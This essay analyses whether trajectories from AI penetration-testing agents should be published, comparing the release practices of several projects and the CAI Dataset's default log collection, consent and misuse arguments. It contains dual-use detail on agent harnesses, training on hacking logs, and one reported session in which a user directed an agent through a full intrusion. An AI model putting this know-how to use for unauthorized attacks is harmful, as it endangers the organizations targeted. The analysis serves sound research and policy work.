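# Whether to publish training data from AI-assisted hacking

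## What hacking trajectories contain and what a publisher must decide

Companies and researchers increasingly use AI agents to look for security weaknesses in computer systems. The software that runs such an agent normally keeps a full log of each session, called a trajectory. It contains the user's instructions, the language model's replies, the commands that ran and their output. Other researchers can study trajectories to check a result or see where an agent went wrong. Developers can also train new models on them, and a model trained on records of hacking may become better at hacking. Such material is dual use, meaning that it helps both people who defend systems and people who attack them.

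Anyone who holds a collection of trajectories has to decide whether to publish it, share it under conditions or keep it private. In the fullest public case, *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a large collection that the Spanish company Alias Robotics supplies only to partner organizations and customers. Three arguments dominate the debate. The first is that the capability already exists, so a release adds little. The second is that restricted access deters casual misuse by people who would not spend much effort, money or time to get the material. The third is that redaction, the removal or replacement of parts of a record, takes out what is dangerous. The strength of each argument depends partly on what a trajectory contains.

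### How an agent carries out a security test

A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a system. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) distinguishes it from a vulnerability assessment, which usually runs automatically and does not exploit the weaknesses it finds. A penetration tester does exploit them, which proves that they are real. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into stages: reconnaissance, scanning, vulnerability discovery, exploitation, and then what an intruder does once inside, such as keeping access and copying data out.

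A language model only produces text. To carry out a test, it needs a harness, which is software that lets the model run tools and records what the model does. The harness sends the model a task, and the model returns text that includes a command. The harness runs the command on a real or simulated machine and adds the output to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the budget runs out.

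The harness in *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) is only 630 lines of Python. Its planner maintains a list of tasks for the whole session. Its executor issues commands for a single task and returns a summary, after which the harness discards the executor and its short-term memory. The harness stores the exact prompt, raw reply and cost of every model call, along with the exact text, output and any error messages of every command.

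Most of this has to pass through the harness anyway, because the model has no other source of information about what its last command did. Writing it to disk takes almost no extra effort, and researchers need the record to compare models and explain failures. Happe and Cito keep the logs on a separate machine from the one that runs the commands, so an agent cannot alter the record of its own session.

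Many sessions take place on purpose-built targets. In a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), the target contains a secret string, the flag, and finding it proves that the attempt succeeded, so scoring can be automatic. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) packaged 658 such challenges from competitions held between 2011 and 2025. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) tested general coding agents on 104 web challenges. It used a new random flag for every run and counted a challenge as solved only if the matching string appeared in the transcript.

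### A five-line example

In this invented log, an agent checks whether a practice account still works on a training server.

| Line | What the harness recorded | Secret | Identifies the target | Shows technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task: confirm that the account "student", password "blue-kettle", can log in at training-server.example | The password | The server's address | |
| 2 | Action: enter that name and password in the login form | | | The first attempt |
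| 3 | Result: the page refuses the login and asks for an email address as the account name | | | The clue |
| 4 | Action: try again with the name student@training-server.example | | The address, inside another string | The correction |
| 5 | Result: the page accepts the login and displays the flag "practice-only" | The flag | | Confirmation that the correction worked |

The three kinds of content overlap. Line 4 names the target and shows the technique in the same few words. If an editor replaced the password, the flag and both copies of the address, a reader could still follow how the agent got from a refusal to a successful login.

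Real trajectories are far longer and messier. Zhuo and colleagues stopped their agents after 40 turns, while other researchers allow several hundred. Trajectories can also contain secrets from the user or the target. Mayoral-Vilches found that users paste their own live passwords into prompts. A successful test may end with the target's account credentials in the output.

### How a log becomes training data

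Offensive-security training data consists of trajectories or other records of hacking that developers use to train a model. The most direct method is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behavior. The developer gives the model a log up to some point and adjusts the model's parameters to bring its output closer to the next step in the log.

In reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, the model attempts a task many times, a program checks each outcome (such as whether the flag appeared), and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. This method needs tasks and a checker, but not anybody else's trajectories. If a publisher withholds logs but releases the practice targets, others can still use this method to train a better hacking model.

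Both methods require a model whose parameters the developer can change. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model, although Happe and colleagues note that the hardware it needs limits who does so in practice. Developers can use a closed-weight model only through its maker's service, and the maker can decide what further training to allow.

The mistakes in a log are valuable to a developer. Without lines 2 and 3, the sample log would show a correct login but not what to do when a login fails. Ding (2026) observes in *AgentHER* that developers routinely discard failed trajectories, although a session that missed its goal is often a correct demonstration of some other task.

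The clearest measurements come from ordinary desktop work. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 619 failed sessions by six agents and found that 78% of the errors became visible only three or more steps after the step that caused them, with a median delay of 17 steps. They then assembled 8,577 trajectories in which an agent makes a real mistake, continues without detecting it and eventually repairs it. After fine-tuning on these, an open-weight model detected 35.2% of the errors it inherited, up from 19.9%. It also improved on tasks it began from scratch. On one benchmark, the share it solved in at least one of three tries rose from 9.2% to 24.5%.

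*ReTerm* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that type commands in a terminal, which is closer to how hacking agents operate. A stronger model picked up where a weaker one had failed, and filtering left about 10,000 successful recoveries. The weaker model was then trained only on the recovery, with its own failed attempt included as context, so it was not trained to reproduce the mistake.

Neither project involved hacking, but they make it plausible that failed steps in a hacking log are valuable too. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RangeFactory*, worked on that assumption when they gathered 5,541 trajectories of attacks on simulated company networks and deliberately kept the failures. About half the trajectories reach the final objective and 30% make no progress. The group has not yet tested what a model gains from them. Zhuo and colleagues instead trained only on sessions that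 captured the flag, though these can still contain many failed steps.

### What separates a trajectory from other hacking material

An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of one particular vulnerability. Its discoverer can warn the maker of the affected software and wait for a patch before publishing. Happe and colleagues point out that this custom, known as responsible disclosure, does not work for hacking agents, because an agent has no single target whose owner one could warn. A trajectory has features of both an exploit and an agent, since it may contain a working exploit, which a patch can block, along with a way of investigating systems, which no patch affects.

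Unlike a hacking tool, which is a program that somebody runs, a trajectory does nothing until a person reads it or a developer trains a model on it. Happe and Cito supply software that replays a recorded attack on screen without executing its commands.

A benchmark task includes a target and a test for success, but not a solution. Mayoral-Vilches excludes pure benchmarks from his comparison of training datasets for this reason. The difference between benchmarks and training datasets shrinks once someone has a capable agent, since running it on the tasks produces trajectories.

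A written walkthrough is a person's account, after the event, of how to solve a challenge. It may omit the failed attempts and the raw output, but it can still help produce trajectories. Zhuo and colleagues collected 8,361 walkthroughs from the web and matched 252 of them to their challenges. When they gave models a matching walkthrough as a hint, the average number of challenges solved rose from 168 to 217 out of 658. They then removed the hints from the resulting logs. Cyber-Zero, an earlier system that *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) describes, uses no practice machine. One language model plays the hacker and another imitates the terminal, turning a walkthrough into an interactive sequence that includes troubleshooting.

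This matters for counterfactual availability, which is what a misuser could obtain if this publisher released nothing. A fair estimate has to include the trajectories already online and those that someone could make from public walkthroughs and tasks, whatever money and skill that takes.

### The choices open to a publisher

A publisher has six basic options:

- Open release lets anyone download the trajectories. Happe and Cito published logs of attacks on a practice network of Windows servers. Running that network takes at least 32 to 48 gigabytes of memory and about 190 gigabytes of disk space, which they argue shuts out students and many academics.
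- Releasing code without trajectories gives others the means to generate their own. Zhuo and colleagues, for example, promised to release their source code and data-processing pipeline.
- Restricted access limits the trajectories to people or organizations that the publisher has approved, sometimes under a paid license. Jiang and colleagues chose a research-only policy. Their raw trajectories must first pass a security review, which may end in redaction or refusal.
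- A redacted release makes trajectories public after the publisher has removed or replaced parts of them.
- Releasing statistics only gives outsiders success rates, costs and counts, but no session to read or train on.
- With no release, the publisher keeps everything.

Publishers can combine these options. Dhakal and colleagues released their harness, a table with a row for each of 1,456 attempts, and two sample trajectories without the flags. They withheld the full logs to avoid distributing more attack material than other researchers need to reproduce the work.

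A publisher can also make choices before recording starts. The attack sessions in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) use made-up credentials and network addresses reserved for testing, so nobody can replay a session against a real system without deliberately adapting it. This is a sensible precaution against copying and pasting, but it offers less protection against a reader or trained model that can adapt the session.

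The options also differ in how easily a publisher can reverse them. A company that restricts access at first can open the collection later, but it cannot recall copies after an open release.

### Two harms with different remedies

The first harm is to people and organizations that appear in the logs. A trajectory from a real engagement may reveal a client's internal server names, an unrepaired weakness or a tester's password. The publisher can often identify these victims before release. It can delete their details, ask for their consent, warn them to change a password or wait until they have fixed the weakness. It can also avoid most of the problem by recording only on practice machines.

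The second harm falls on future victims of a person or model that learned from the trajectories. Nobody can list these victims in advance, and deleting names from the logs does not protect them, because others can still learn the technique from the logs. The publisher can limit who receives the material, leave out the most instructive parts or release nothing. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the expected harm with a release minus the expected harm without it. If attackers can easily get equally good training data elsewhere, the marginal risk may be small even when someone could learn a great deal from the trajectories.

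That reasoning does not apply to the first harm, because a client's password or server name may not be public anywhere else, however many hacking logs are already online.

The cases above show that hacking logs can pose one problem without the other. Happe and Cito recorded attacks on a practice network, and Jiang and colleagues used isolated networks with invented credentials and publicly known vulnerabilities. Neither collection exposes a real client, yet one group published its logs openly and the other restricted them. The two releases differ only in how they treat the second harm, teaching attackers how to hack. The reverse is also possible. The log of a failed, routine test on a named hospital might teach an attacker nothing new about hacking but still show which of the hospital's servers to try first. Licensing that log only to vetted security firms would do little to protect the hospital,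 since every firm could read its name.

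## The case for open publication

Researchers who publish hacking agents, or the means to train them, usually defend the decision in a paragraph or two at the end of a paper. Lin, Jones and colleagues give one of the clearest defenses in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (December 2025). They tested AI agents and ten human professionals on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid vulnerabilities and finished second overall, ahead of nine of the professionals. They then released it as open source.

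### Four reasons for releasing an agent

Lin and colleagues give four reasons for the release in their ethics statement. They credit the reasoning to Cybench and BountyBench, two earlier sets of hacking tasks for AI agents. Several of the team also worked on those projects, so the citations reflect one group's settled policy more than three independent judgments.

Their first reason is that offensive agents are dual use and defenders badly need them. An organization that wants a penetration test can hire people, which is expensive and can't be done continuously. It can also buy a closed product such as XBOW, an autonomous testing system that many organizations can't access. An open agent is a third option. The cheaper version of ARTEMIS cost $18.21 an hour to run, or about $38,000 for a year of full-time work, while the average penetration tester in the United States earns about $125,000.

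That comparison makes the agent look slightly better than it was. The version that finished second cost $59 an hour, nearly as much as a person. The cheaper version beat half of the professionals, and only six of its eleven reports were valid. Even so, an organization that has never been able to afford a test might gladly accept those terms.

The second reason is that "the marginal increase in risk is minimal given other released works", and that such tools are easy to create. The rest of the case depends heavily on this claim that the capability already exists.

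The third argument is that regulators need evidence to make informed decisions. When the study appeared, leading models scored around 50% or below on the standard hacking benchmarks, even though criminals and state-backed hackers were already using AI successfully. Lin and colleagues infer that the benchmarks leave out much of what matters on a live network, so a regulator who relied on them would have underestimated the danger. This is a good argument for running the study and publishing its results, but a weaker one for releasing the agent, because a regulator can read the results without the agent.

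The last reason is that "reproducibility and transparency are crucial". The researchers released the agent's code along with "study artifacts" that they do not itemize. The paper also lists every reported flaw, with network addresses masked, and includes an excerpt from one of the agent's logs with a password removed. The university fixed all the flaws before publication. The researchers kept the professionals' screen recordings on encrypted servers with restricted access and promised to delete them after a set period.

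Nobody outside the university can repeat the experiment, because its target was a private network that strangers may not attack and the flaws no longer exist. Lin and colleagues list runnable copies of the environment as future work. Until those exist, an outsider who doubts the results can check them only against the recorded trajectories, so reproducibility is a better argument for publishing trajectories than for publishing the agent. But trajectories from a real network are also the ones most likely to expose a real organization.

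During the study, a researcher watched every agent session and could stop it at any moment, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. Someone who downloads ARTEMIS can use it without any supervision.

### Wider access and a public measure of capability

In its *Cybersecurity AI (CAI)* documentation, Alias Robotics, the company behind the CAI Dataset, defends its open harness partly as a way of "democratizing" the technology. It says advanced tools should be available to the whole security community, including independent researchers, and not only to state actors and well-funded companies. It also argues that the makers of closed products waste effort by repeatedly building the same thing, because they use similar techniques on top of the same few models.

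The second principle is transparency about what AI can do. Alias Robotics accuses the companies that sell language models of "undermining their cybersecurity capabilities", by which it seems to mean understating them, and calls this dangerous and misleading. An open harness lets anyone test a model. This argument differs from the Stanford group's appeal to regulators because Alias Robotics treats the model makers as an interested party whose reports the public should be able to check.

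The harness is only partly open, since it is free for research but requires a license for professional or commercial use. The company also forbids illegal use and asks people not to use the code for cybercrime. These terms constrain a security firm with a legal department far more than they do a criminal.

Alias Robotics also applies the principles only in part, since it publishes the harness but supplies its large collection of trajectories only to partners and customers. If defenders everywhere deserve the tool, the company needs a further argument for why they do not deserve the training data. However, the harness has built-in logging, so anyone who runs it can start their own collection.

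### Authors who concede the danger

Two papers by the same five researchers, from Amazon Web Services and Monash University, come closer to the question of training data. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on hacking sessions simulated from public walkthroughs. They argue that a shortage of good training data fundamentally limits open-weight hacking agents. Many participants in hacking competitions publish walkthroughs, but most competitions keep their practice machines available only briefly, and without the machines nobody can record an agent's real attempts.

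In their impact statement, they accept that others could use the same capabilities to attack systems or develop malicious tools. They add that their approach "further amplifies this concern", because it removes the need for practice machines and may make it easier for both attackers and defenders to get started. They still conclude that open research and transparency, "balanced with appropriate safeguards", strengthen collective security, but they do not name any safeguards.

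In the ethics statement for CTF-Dojo, the group's collection of practice challenges that run on real software, Zhuo and colleagues again concede that they are lowering the technical barrier to training powerful agents, and again favor open research with "thoughtful safeguards". In both papers they say advanced hacking ability will soon spread, which makes withholding their work look futile. But the two methods carry somewhat different risks, because one produces imitation sessions of uncertain accuracy, while the other produces verified sessions and a set of targets on which anyone can train further. Since they reach the same conclusion about both, it probably owes more to a general belief in openness than to an assessment of either release.

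The group released less than the language suggests. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, has a copy of the project's description from about September 2025 on its *Cyber-Zero* page. The description lists code for generating simulated sessions, checking their quality and converting them for training, as well as a harness and repaired versions of three benchmarks. It does not list the 9,464 finished trajectories or the trained models. The license forbids commercial use. Ecosyste.ms records an update to the repository in February 2026, so the contents may have changed.

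When the researchers promised to release CTF-Dojo's code and data pipeline, they did not mention the 486 trajectories they used for training or the resulting models.

Withholding finished trajectories makes the work somewhat harder to repeat, since Zhuo and colleagues note that generating thousands of long trajectories takes substantial computing resources. But it does not keep the method secret. For CTF-Dojo, they deliberately avoided OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, whose terms restrict this kind of use, and collected trajectories with open-weight models instead. Anyone with enough hardware can do the same without a model company's permission.

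### A dataset published with no risk identified

Ginige, Marasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Pen-Strategist*, went further in what they released and conceded less. They built a dataset of 2,165 entries to teach a model to choose the next move in a penetration test. The entries come from 240 deliberately vulnerable practice machines on the platforms Hack The Box and VulnHub. For 40 of the machines, a person followed a walkthrough, broke in and recorded the reasoning behind each decision. For the other 200, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code converted existing walkthroughs into the same format without attacking the machines.

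Each entry describes the situation so far, the last step and its result, and the next strategy and the reason for choosing it. An entry is shorter than a raw trajectory but still clearly offensive-security training data, and its explanations may make it more instructive than a log of the same length. The group published the dataset, the code that collected it and the training code for both of its models. Its list of published materials does not include the models' weights.

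Ginige and colleagues offer two practical arguments for making such material public. Other researchers can add entries in the same format, which the group could not afford to do alone, and extend the approach to defensive work such as log analysis and digital forensics. A company can also run the resulting model on its own hardware, so it does not have to send details of its network and its unrepaired weaknesses to an outside AI provider, as it would with a commercial model. This second point is among the best arguments for open release, because a closed service cannot easily match that benefit.

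Their ethics statement is much thinner. In it, they write that they "do not identify any potential risks to society" because the data come from simulated public platforms. That rules out exposing real clients, but it doesn't address what a model learns from the data. In the same paper, the group reports that its trained model made three automated hacking systems more successful than GPT-5 did, and an attacker could want that improvement as much as a defender. Most of the statement concerns a survey of 12 security experts, which a university ethics committee had approved. The approval covered the survey's participants, not the people whom misuse of the dataset might harm.

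The five projects differ in what they made available:

| Project | Code | Trajectories or other training data | Trained model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS (Lin and colleagues) | Released | Log excerpts in the paper; other "study artifacts" not itemized | None trained; the agent uses existing models |
| CAI framework (Alias Robotics) | Released; commercial use needs a license | Restricted to partners and customers | Not part of the framework, which works with models from many suppliers |
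| Cyber-Zero (Zhuo and colleagues) | Released for non-commercial use | Not listed in the 2025 description | Not listed in the 2025 description |
| CTF-Dojo (Zhuo and colleagues) | Promised, with the data pipeline | Not mentioned in the promise | Not mentioned in the promise |
| Pen-Strategist (Ginige and colleagues) | Released | Released | Not listed |

Only Pen-Strategist clearly published a full training dataset. The other papers argue for openness in terms that would cover trajectories, but they mainly released, or promised to release, software.

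### The older argument over exploits

This debate began long before computers. A treatise on locks edited by Charles Tomlinson in 1853 defends open discussion of their weaknesses because thieves "know already much more than we can teach them". Security researchers revived the debate in the 1990s, when many began posting complete details of software flaws on public mailing lists, often with working exploits. This practice became known as full disclosure.

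Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, attacked full disclosure of software flaws in his 2001 essay *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. He pointed to Code Red, Nimda and other worms that had recently spread through flaws after researchers published instructions for exploiting them. He argued that people could warn the public about a flaw without publishing such instructions. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, defended full disclosure in a 2007 essay, calling it a "damned good idea". He wrote that software companies had ignored private reports for years and began to fix flaws promptly only when publicity made delay embarrassing.

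Hacking tools raised the same dispute. In 2003 H. D. Moore started Metasploit, an open-source framework that gathers exploits in one place and makes them much easier to run. Testers use it to prove that a weakness is real and to check that a fix works, but intruders can use it too.

Researchers today still make part of this case. The old claim that criminals already know has become the claim that publication adds minimal risk, and the hope of giving defenders the same tools as attackers has hardly changed. Schneier's best argument, that publishing an exploit pushes a particular company to repair a particular product, applies less well here, because a trajectory that teaches a general way of investigating systems puts no pressure on anyone. The nearest equivalent is the transparency principle at Alias Robotics, which aims to embarrass model makers into being frank about what their products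 can do. Testing the models in public would achieve that without anyone publishing training data.

### What conferences ask of authors

Conference rules help explain why these statements exist and why they are so short. Lin and colleagues' study and *Cyber-Zero* both appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. ICLR encourages authors to add a statement on reproducibility and, where relevant, one on ethics.

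NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, has authors complete a checklist. They state whether they provide open access to their data and code, and "no" is an acceptable answer. They also answer questions about harm to society and about safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse. The organizers suggest usage rules, access limits or safety filters. They acknowledge that effective safeguards are difficult and ask for a good-faith effort.

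USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, has a stronger presumption in favor of release. Its organizers expect authors to share their research materials by default and to explain anything they hold back. They also require a discussion of ethics.

Under rules like these, authors who withhold a dataset must explain why, while those who release one need only show that they have considered the consequences. None of the three conferences requires an estimate of the added risk or sets a level of danger above which authors should not publish. A paragraph that acknowledges the danger and expresses confidence in openness is generally enough. The fact that peer reviewers accepted such a paper is therefore weak evidence that releasing the dataset was wise.

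### The missing measurement

The main objection to all these statements is that the research groups assert that the benefits outweigh the harm without measuring the balance. Zhuo and colleagues report that preparing a single practice challenge can take an expert an hour, and that their software does it in half a second on average. These figures show precisely how much faster preparation has become, but not who will take advantage of it. None of the groups estimates how many defenders or attackers will use its release, or describes a result that would have persuaded it not to publish.

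The best reply is that people who withhold their work have not measured the balance of harm and benefit either. Misuse is hard to trace to one release, and the benefit to defenders is hard to observe until they have the tool. Secrecy also does harm, because weaknesses stay unrepaired when nobody has the means to look for them. If neither side can measure the balance, advocates of openness can appeal to the ordinary scientific practice of publishing.

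Some of the benefits are also well documented. Zhuo and colleagues examined three public hacking benchmarks for Cyber-Zero and repaired the 6% of challenges that were faulty, and one of Cybench's creators helped them verify a problem. While building CTF-Dojo, they found four errors in a public archive of challenges. Nobody outside the original teams could have made those corrections if the material had been private. The projects also depend on code that others have published. The sub-agents in ARTEMIS run on a modified copy of OpenAI's open-source Codex harness, and Ginige and colleagues collected their data by hand with a modified version of PentestGPT, an earlier hacking assistant.

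This reply is persuasive for benchmarks and harnesses, where outsiders have found errors and built new work. It is less persuasive for large sets of trajectories. So few groups have published them that there is little comparable record of benefit. Nobody can withdraw an open release, so although the effects of both choices are uncertain, wrongly publishing is a more serious mistake than wrongly withholding.

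Measuring what a release adds is also more feasible than the reply implies, and the Stanford study contains a partial measurement. With the same GPT-5 model, ARTEMIS beat five of the ten professionals, OpenAI's Codex harness beat two and an older research harness beat none. ARTEMIS gave no significant advantage over the older harness on Cybench's simpler, self-contained challenges. Lin and colleagues could have used these figures in their ethics statement to show where the release added capability and where it did not. A group that publishes trajectories could run an equivalent test before release by training one model on its own logs and another on the best public data, then comparing the two.

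## The case for licensed access: the CAI Dataset

Alias Robotics' hacking harness, CAI, sends a log of every session back to the company unless the user turns this feature off. The company licenses the logs to partners and customers. Licensing is a middle course between publishing hacking trajectories and withholding them, and Mayoral-Vilches, who works at the company, defends it in his paper on the CAI Dataset.

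### Fourteen months of logs

Mayoral-Vilches writes that the company designed CAI primarily to gather data and only secondarily as a tool for users. He traces the idea to PentestGPT, which he helped build. He says that project showed that a shortage of expert trajectories limited language models in real penetration tests more than any weakness in the underlying models did.

Over the 428 days to May 25, 2026, the company collected 230,935 trajectories containing about 26 million user prompts. The trajectories came from 16,768 internet addresses and take up 18 terabytes. There are about 24 times as many as Zhuo and colleagues generated for Cyber-Zero. Mayoral-Vilches believes the collection is the largest of its kind described so far, and he is probably right given how much larger it is than Cyber-Zero.

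The logs also differ in kind from simulated ones. The median prompt is 75 characters long and the average session contains 113 prompts, so many logs should record a person reading the output and repeatedly redirecting the agent. The logs include failed commands and the attempts to recover from them.

It is less clear how much of this is expert work. About 68,000 of the trajectories, or 30%, come from sessions with a generic or unrecognized username. According to Mayoral-Vilches, these sessions typically run in lab containers, automated test systems and fresh virtual machines. Outside users produced nearly all the other sessions, but he does not describe screening these users for skill. Alias Robotics offers a CAI tutorial for beginners with no security experience.

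### What the prompts ask for

Mayoral-Vilches labeled the prompts with four heuristic rules. By these rules, 36.4% of the prompts are offensive, 20.1% show explicit attacker intent, 27.5% have business or integration value, and 4.4% are defensive. A prompt can have several labels or none.

He concludes that offensive and attacker-intent prompts together make up most of the collection, but the figures do not establish this. The combined share is 56.5% only if no prompt has both labels, and he writes that the categories overlap by construction. If every attacker-intent prompt is also offensive, the combined share is 36.4%. He publishes neither the labelling rules nor an error rate, though a defender who asks how to block an exploit may use much the same words as an attacker who asks how to run it.

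Even with generous allowance for errors, offensive prompts far outnumber defensive ones, by about eight to one. The defensive part still contains more than a million prompts, and Mayoral-Vilches suggests using them to train assistants that sort alerts and analyze logs. A company mainly worried about misuse could license that part alone, but Alias Robotics builds its samples from all the categories. Separating them would be an obvious first step, though imperfect labels would let some offensive material through.

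### Organizations that never agreed to take part

The prompts and logs contain 683,606 references to web addresses on 23,147 domains. CTF and training platforms account for 4,336 of these, or about 0.6% (Mayoral-Vilches puts it at about 0.7%). The domains include 401 in banking and finance, 367 in government or the military, and 55 in health care. One subdomain of an Indonesian telecom company appears 16,170 times, which Mayoral-Vilches interprets as someone mapping the company's internal interfaces.

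A reference does not necessarily indicate an attack, because the list also includes software manuals, social media and vulnerability databases. Even the government category contains a public US database of known flaws. The true share of practice targets is probably well above 0.6%, because another 24% of the references point to private network addresses, which practice labs commonly use, although companies' internal networks use them as well.

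Mayoral-Vilches writes that private addresses and real-world sectors such as banking, telecom, government and cloud services "together dominate" the references, but in his own table they make up 32%, and the four sectors alone make up 7%. About half of all references belong to business domains that his classifier could not categorize.

Still, many real organizations must appear in the logs. Mayoral-Vilches lists bank assessments, private penetration tests and bug-bounty work among the contents. In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to look for flaws and pays for what they find. A company that runs a bounty program or hires a tester has agreed to the test, but that does not mean it has agreed to let the tester's software send the record to another company, or to let that other company license it to customers. An organization that someone attacked without permission has not agreed even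 to the test.

One session may be an attack of that kind. Over about 90 minutes, a user told the agent to carry out every stage of an intrusion against an outside application. The user also mentioned stolen access keys and keeping access after the engagement ended. Mayoral-Vilches presents the session as evidence that AI agents make criminals more capable. However, he quotes only the instructions, not the results, so it could also be an exercise that somebody wrote to sound criminal. He does not mention warning the application's owner.

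### Collection by default

CAI's users are in a better position than their targets, because Alias Robotics tells them that it collects data. In a copy of the software's README, the company asks researchers to contribute usage data instead of paying. It lists system details, usernames, internet addresses, tool usage and "model interactions" among the data it collects. Users can switch off at least part of this collection and keep using the software. Mayoral-Vilches writes that they can disable all of it, but the option described in the README disables only some.

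The notice uses only the phrase "model interactions" for the prompts, replies and command output that make up a whole trajectory. The company says its purposes are to improve CAI and publish open security research, and does not mention licensing logs to customers. Elsewhere in the file, it describes CAI as "not a profit-seeking initiative". This copy may be out of date, but anyone who installed that version could reasonably have expected the company to study the logs without selling access to them.

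Mayoral-Vilches argues that users know the company logs their inputs and accept this because AI makes them more productive. He infers their awareness from the notice, not from a survey. A user who pastes a live password into a prompt may have weighed the risk or may never have read the notice.

Cua's *Telemetry* describes an agent framework that collects basic performance figures by default but records full conversations only if the user turns that on. If Alias Robotics had used the same rule, its collection would almost certainly be much smaller and overrepresent people with little to hide, but the company would have a far stronger claim to its users' consent.

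Alias Robotics takes a strict view of other firms' telemetry. Its *Case Studies* accuses the maker of the G1 humanoid robot of violating European consent rules by processing audio, video and location data without authorization. CAI differs in that its users receive a notice, but the people and organizations they write about or attack do not.

### The claimed legal basis

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, allows a company to process personal data only on one of six legal grounds. Alias Robotics relies on legitimate interest, under Article 6(1)(f), rather than consent. Legitimate interest covers data that a company needs for a legitimate purpose, unless the interests and rights of the people concerned outweigh that purpose. Alias Robotics defines its interest as maintaining and improving security tools. It also invokes the Article 89 safeguards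 for scientific research.

CNIL, the French data protection authority, expects AI developers to rely on legitimate interests more than any other legal basis, partly because consent is often hard to obtain on a large scale (*Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests to develop an AI system*, 2026). But it accepts this basis only if the developer meets the conditions and has sufficient safeguards. A complaint against Alias Robotics would normally go to the Spanish authority, which applies the same law.

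Mayoral-Vilches states the legal basis in one sentence and does not publish an assessment of whether the company meets the conditions. As a safeguard, he says, the company removes the fields that link a session to a user before it delivers any data. This helps, but people can still reveal who they are in their prompts.

The hardest legal question is probably about purpose. Supplying users' logs to customers is different from using them to improve one's own software, and a user who agreed to the improvement may object to the supply. Article 89 doesn't resolve this, because it requires safeguards for research but doesn't provide a separate ground for processing data. It is also disputable whether licensing to commercial customers counts as scientific research.

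Resolving every GDPR question would still leave much of what the target organizations care about unaddressed. The law protects living people, so a log that reveals the names of a bank's servers may contain no personal data. The bank might have a claim under its contract with the tester or under trade-secret law, but Mayoral-Vilches does not discuss either.

### Public funding

Mayoral-Vilches gives the EU's financial support as another reason for collecting data by default. Since CAI is a product of an EU-funded research program, he treats using it as a contribution to public research. According to the European Innovation Council's *Alias Robotics*, the EU is contributing €2,499,875 of the project's total budget of €3,571,250.

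The project's main purpose was to protect industrial robots. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes it as security software that runs inside a robot and detects unusual behavior. CORDIS's *Revolutionising Industrial Robotics with the Next Generation Robot-Specific AI-Powered Security Platform*, the company's progress report for the year to June 2025, lists CAI as an open-source result but does not mention a dataset. Not much follows from the omission, because data collection had begun only three months before the report's cutoff.

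The grant shows that European officials thought the project worth supporting, but it cannot replace permission from users or the organizations they test. Public funding might even be a reason to give the public more access, for example by giving academic researchers the logs for free. Alias Robotics invites academics to ask about access to its data, and Mayoral-Vilches publishes detailed statistics that anyone can read.

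### What customers can license

Alias Robotics' *Datasets* (2026), the product page for the collection, lists three sample sizes. Customers can use 10 sessions to check that the format works with their systems, 1,000 to experiment with fine-tuning, or about 200,000 to train a model at full scale. The largest sample equals about 87% of the trajectories that Mayoral-Vilches counted in the collection. The logs have grown by an average of 540 sessions a day, and the company plans to offer larger samples as they accumulate.

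Alias Robotics does not say who counts as a partner, describe any background checks or list forbidden uses. Its private contracts may impose strict conditions, but an outsider can't tell from the public description whom the company would refuse, since a customer could be anyone it agrees to sell to.

### Three stated positions

Mayoral-Vilches addresses the danger of misuse in a single paragraph. He first argues that gathering these trajectories in one place "does not change the underlying capability surface", because CAI is open source and people were already producing them. He appears to mean that the collection does not make any new kind of hacking possible. This fits poorly with his premise that a shortage of such logs was the bottleneck. The logs did exist, but on thousands of separate computers, where nobody could have trained a model on all of them.

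Mayoral-Vilches then argues that restricted access makes casual misuse harder. Someone who just wants to experiment cannot download the collection. He does not claim that the restriction would stop a well-funded or patient attacker, which makes his argument more believable.

Finally, he argues that redaction prevents the obvious leaks. The company recommends a procedure for removing items such as passwords, email addresses and CTF flags, but leaves customers to apply it after they receive the logs.

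Only the argument about redaction concerns the people and organizations that appear in the logs. Mayoral-Vilches gives no argument for including organizations that never agreed to take part.

### Why isolated organizations want the data

The argument for letting anyone have the logs starts with the fact that many security workers cannot use a model that runs on another company's servers. They work on classified networks, on networks with no internet connection, or under contracts that forbid sending data outside. Yet Mayoral-Vilches observes that AI companies increasingly offer their most capable hacking models only as remote services for approved users. His example is GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was then offering as a limited preview for authorized defensive work.

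Even organizations that can use remote services have reason to worry about them. Testers routinely include internal server names and other sensitive details in their prompts, so a few AI companies could accumulate information about the weaknesses of a large share of the world's important systems. Mayoral-Vilches warns that a breach or political misuse of one such store could cause disruption on a national scale. He concludes that security teams need private models on their own hardware. In his view, these models need training data from real operators because a model can't learn every part of a real engagement, such as staying within the agreed scope, from rewards for capturing flags.

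Defenders do need private models, and those on isolated networks have few alternatives. Mayoral-Vilches is less convincing when he writes that such models "can only be trained" on a collection that captures what operators do, because he cites a counterexample. Normann, Happe and colleagues trained a small local model on 1,000 automatically generated traces and then with reinforcement learning. On the narrow task of gaining administrator rights on Linux machines, it succeeded 95.8% of the time, within two percentage points of a leading commercial model. Real engagements are much more varied, so operator data may well help with them. But Mayoral-Vilches, who sketches several ways to train on the CAI Dataset, reports no experiment comparing a model trained on it with one trained on public or generated data.

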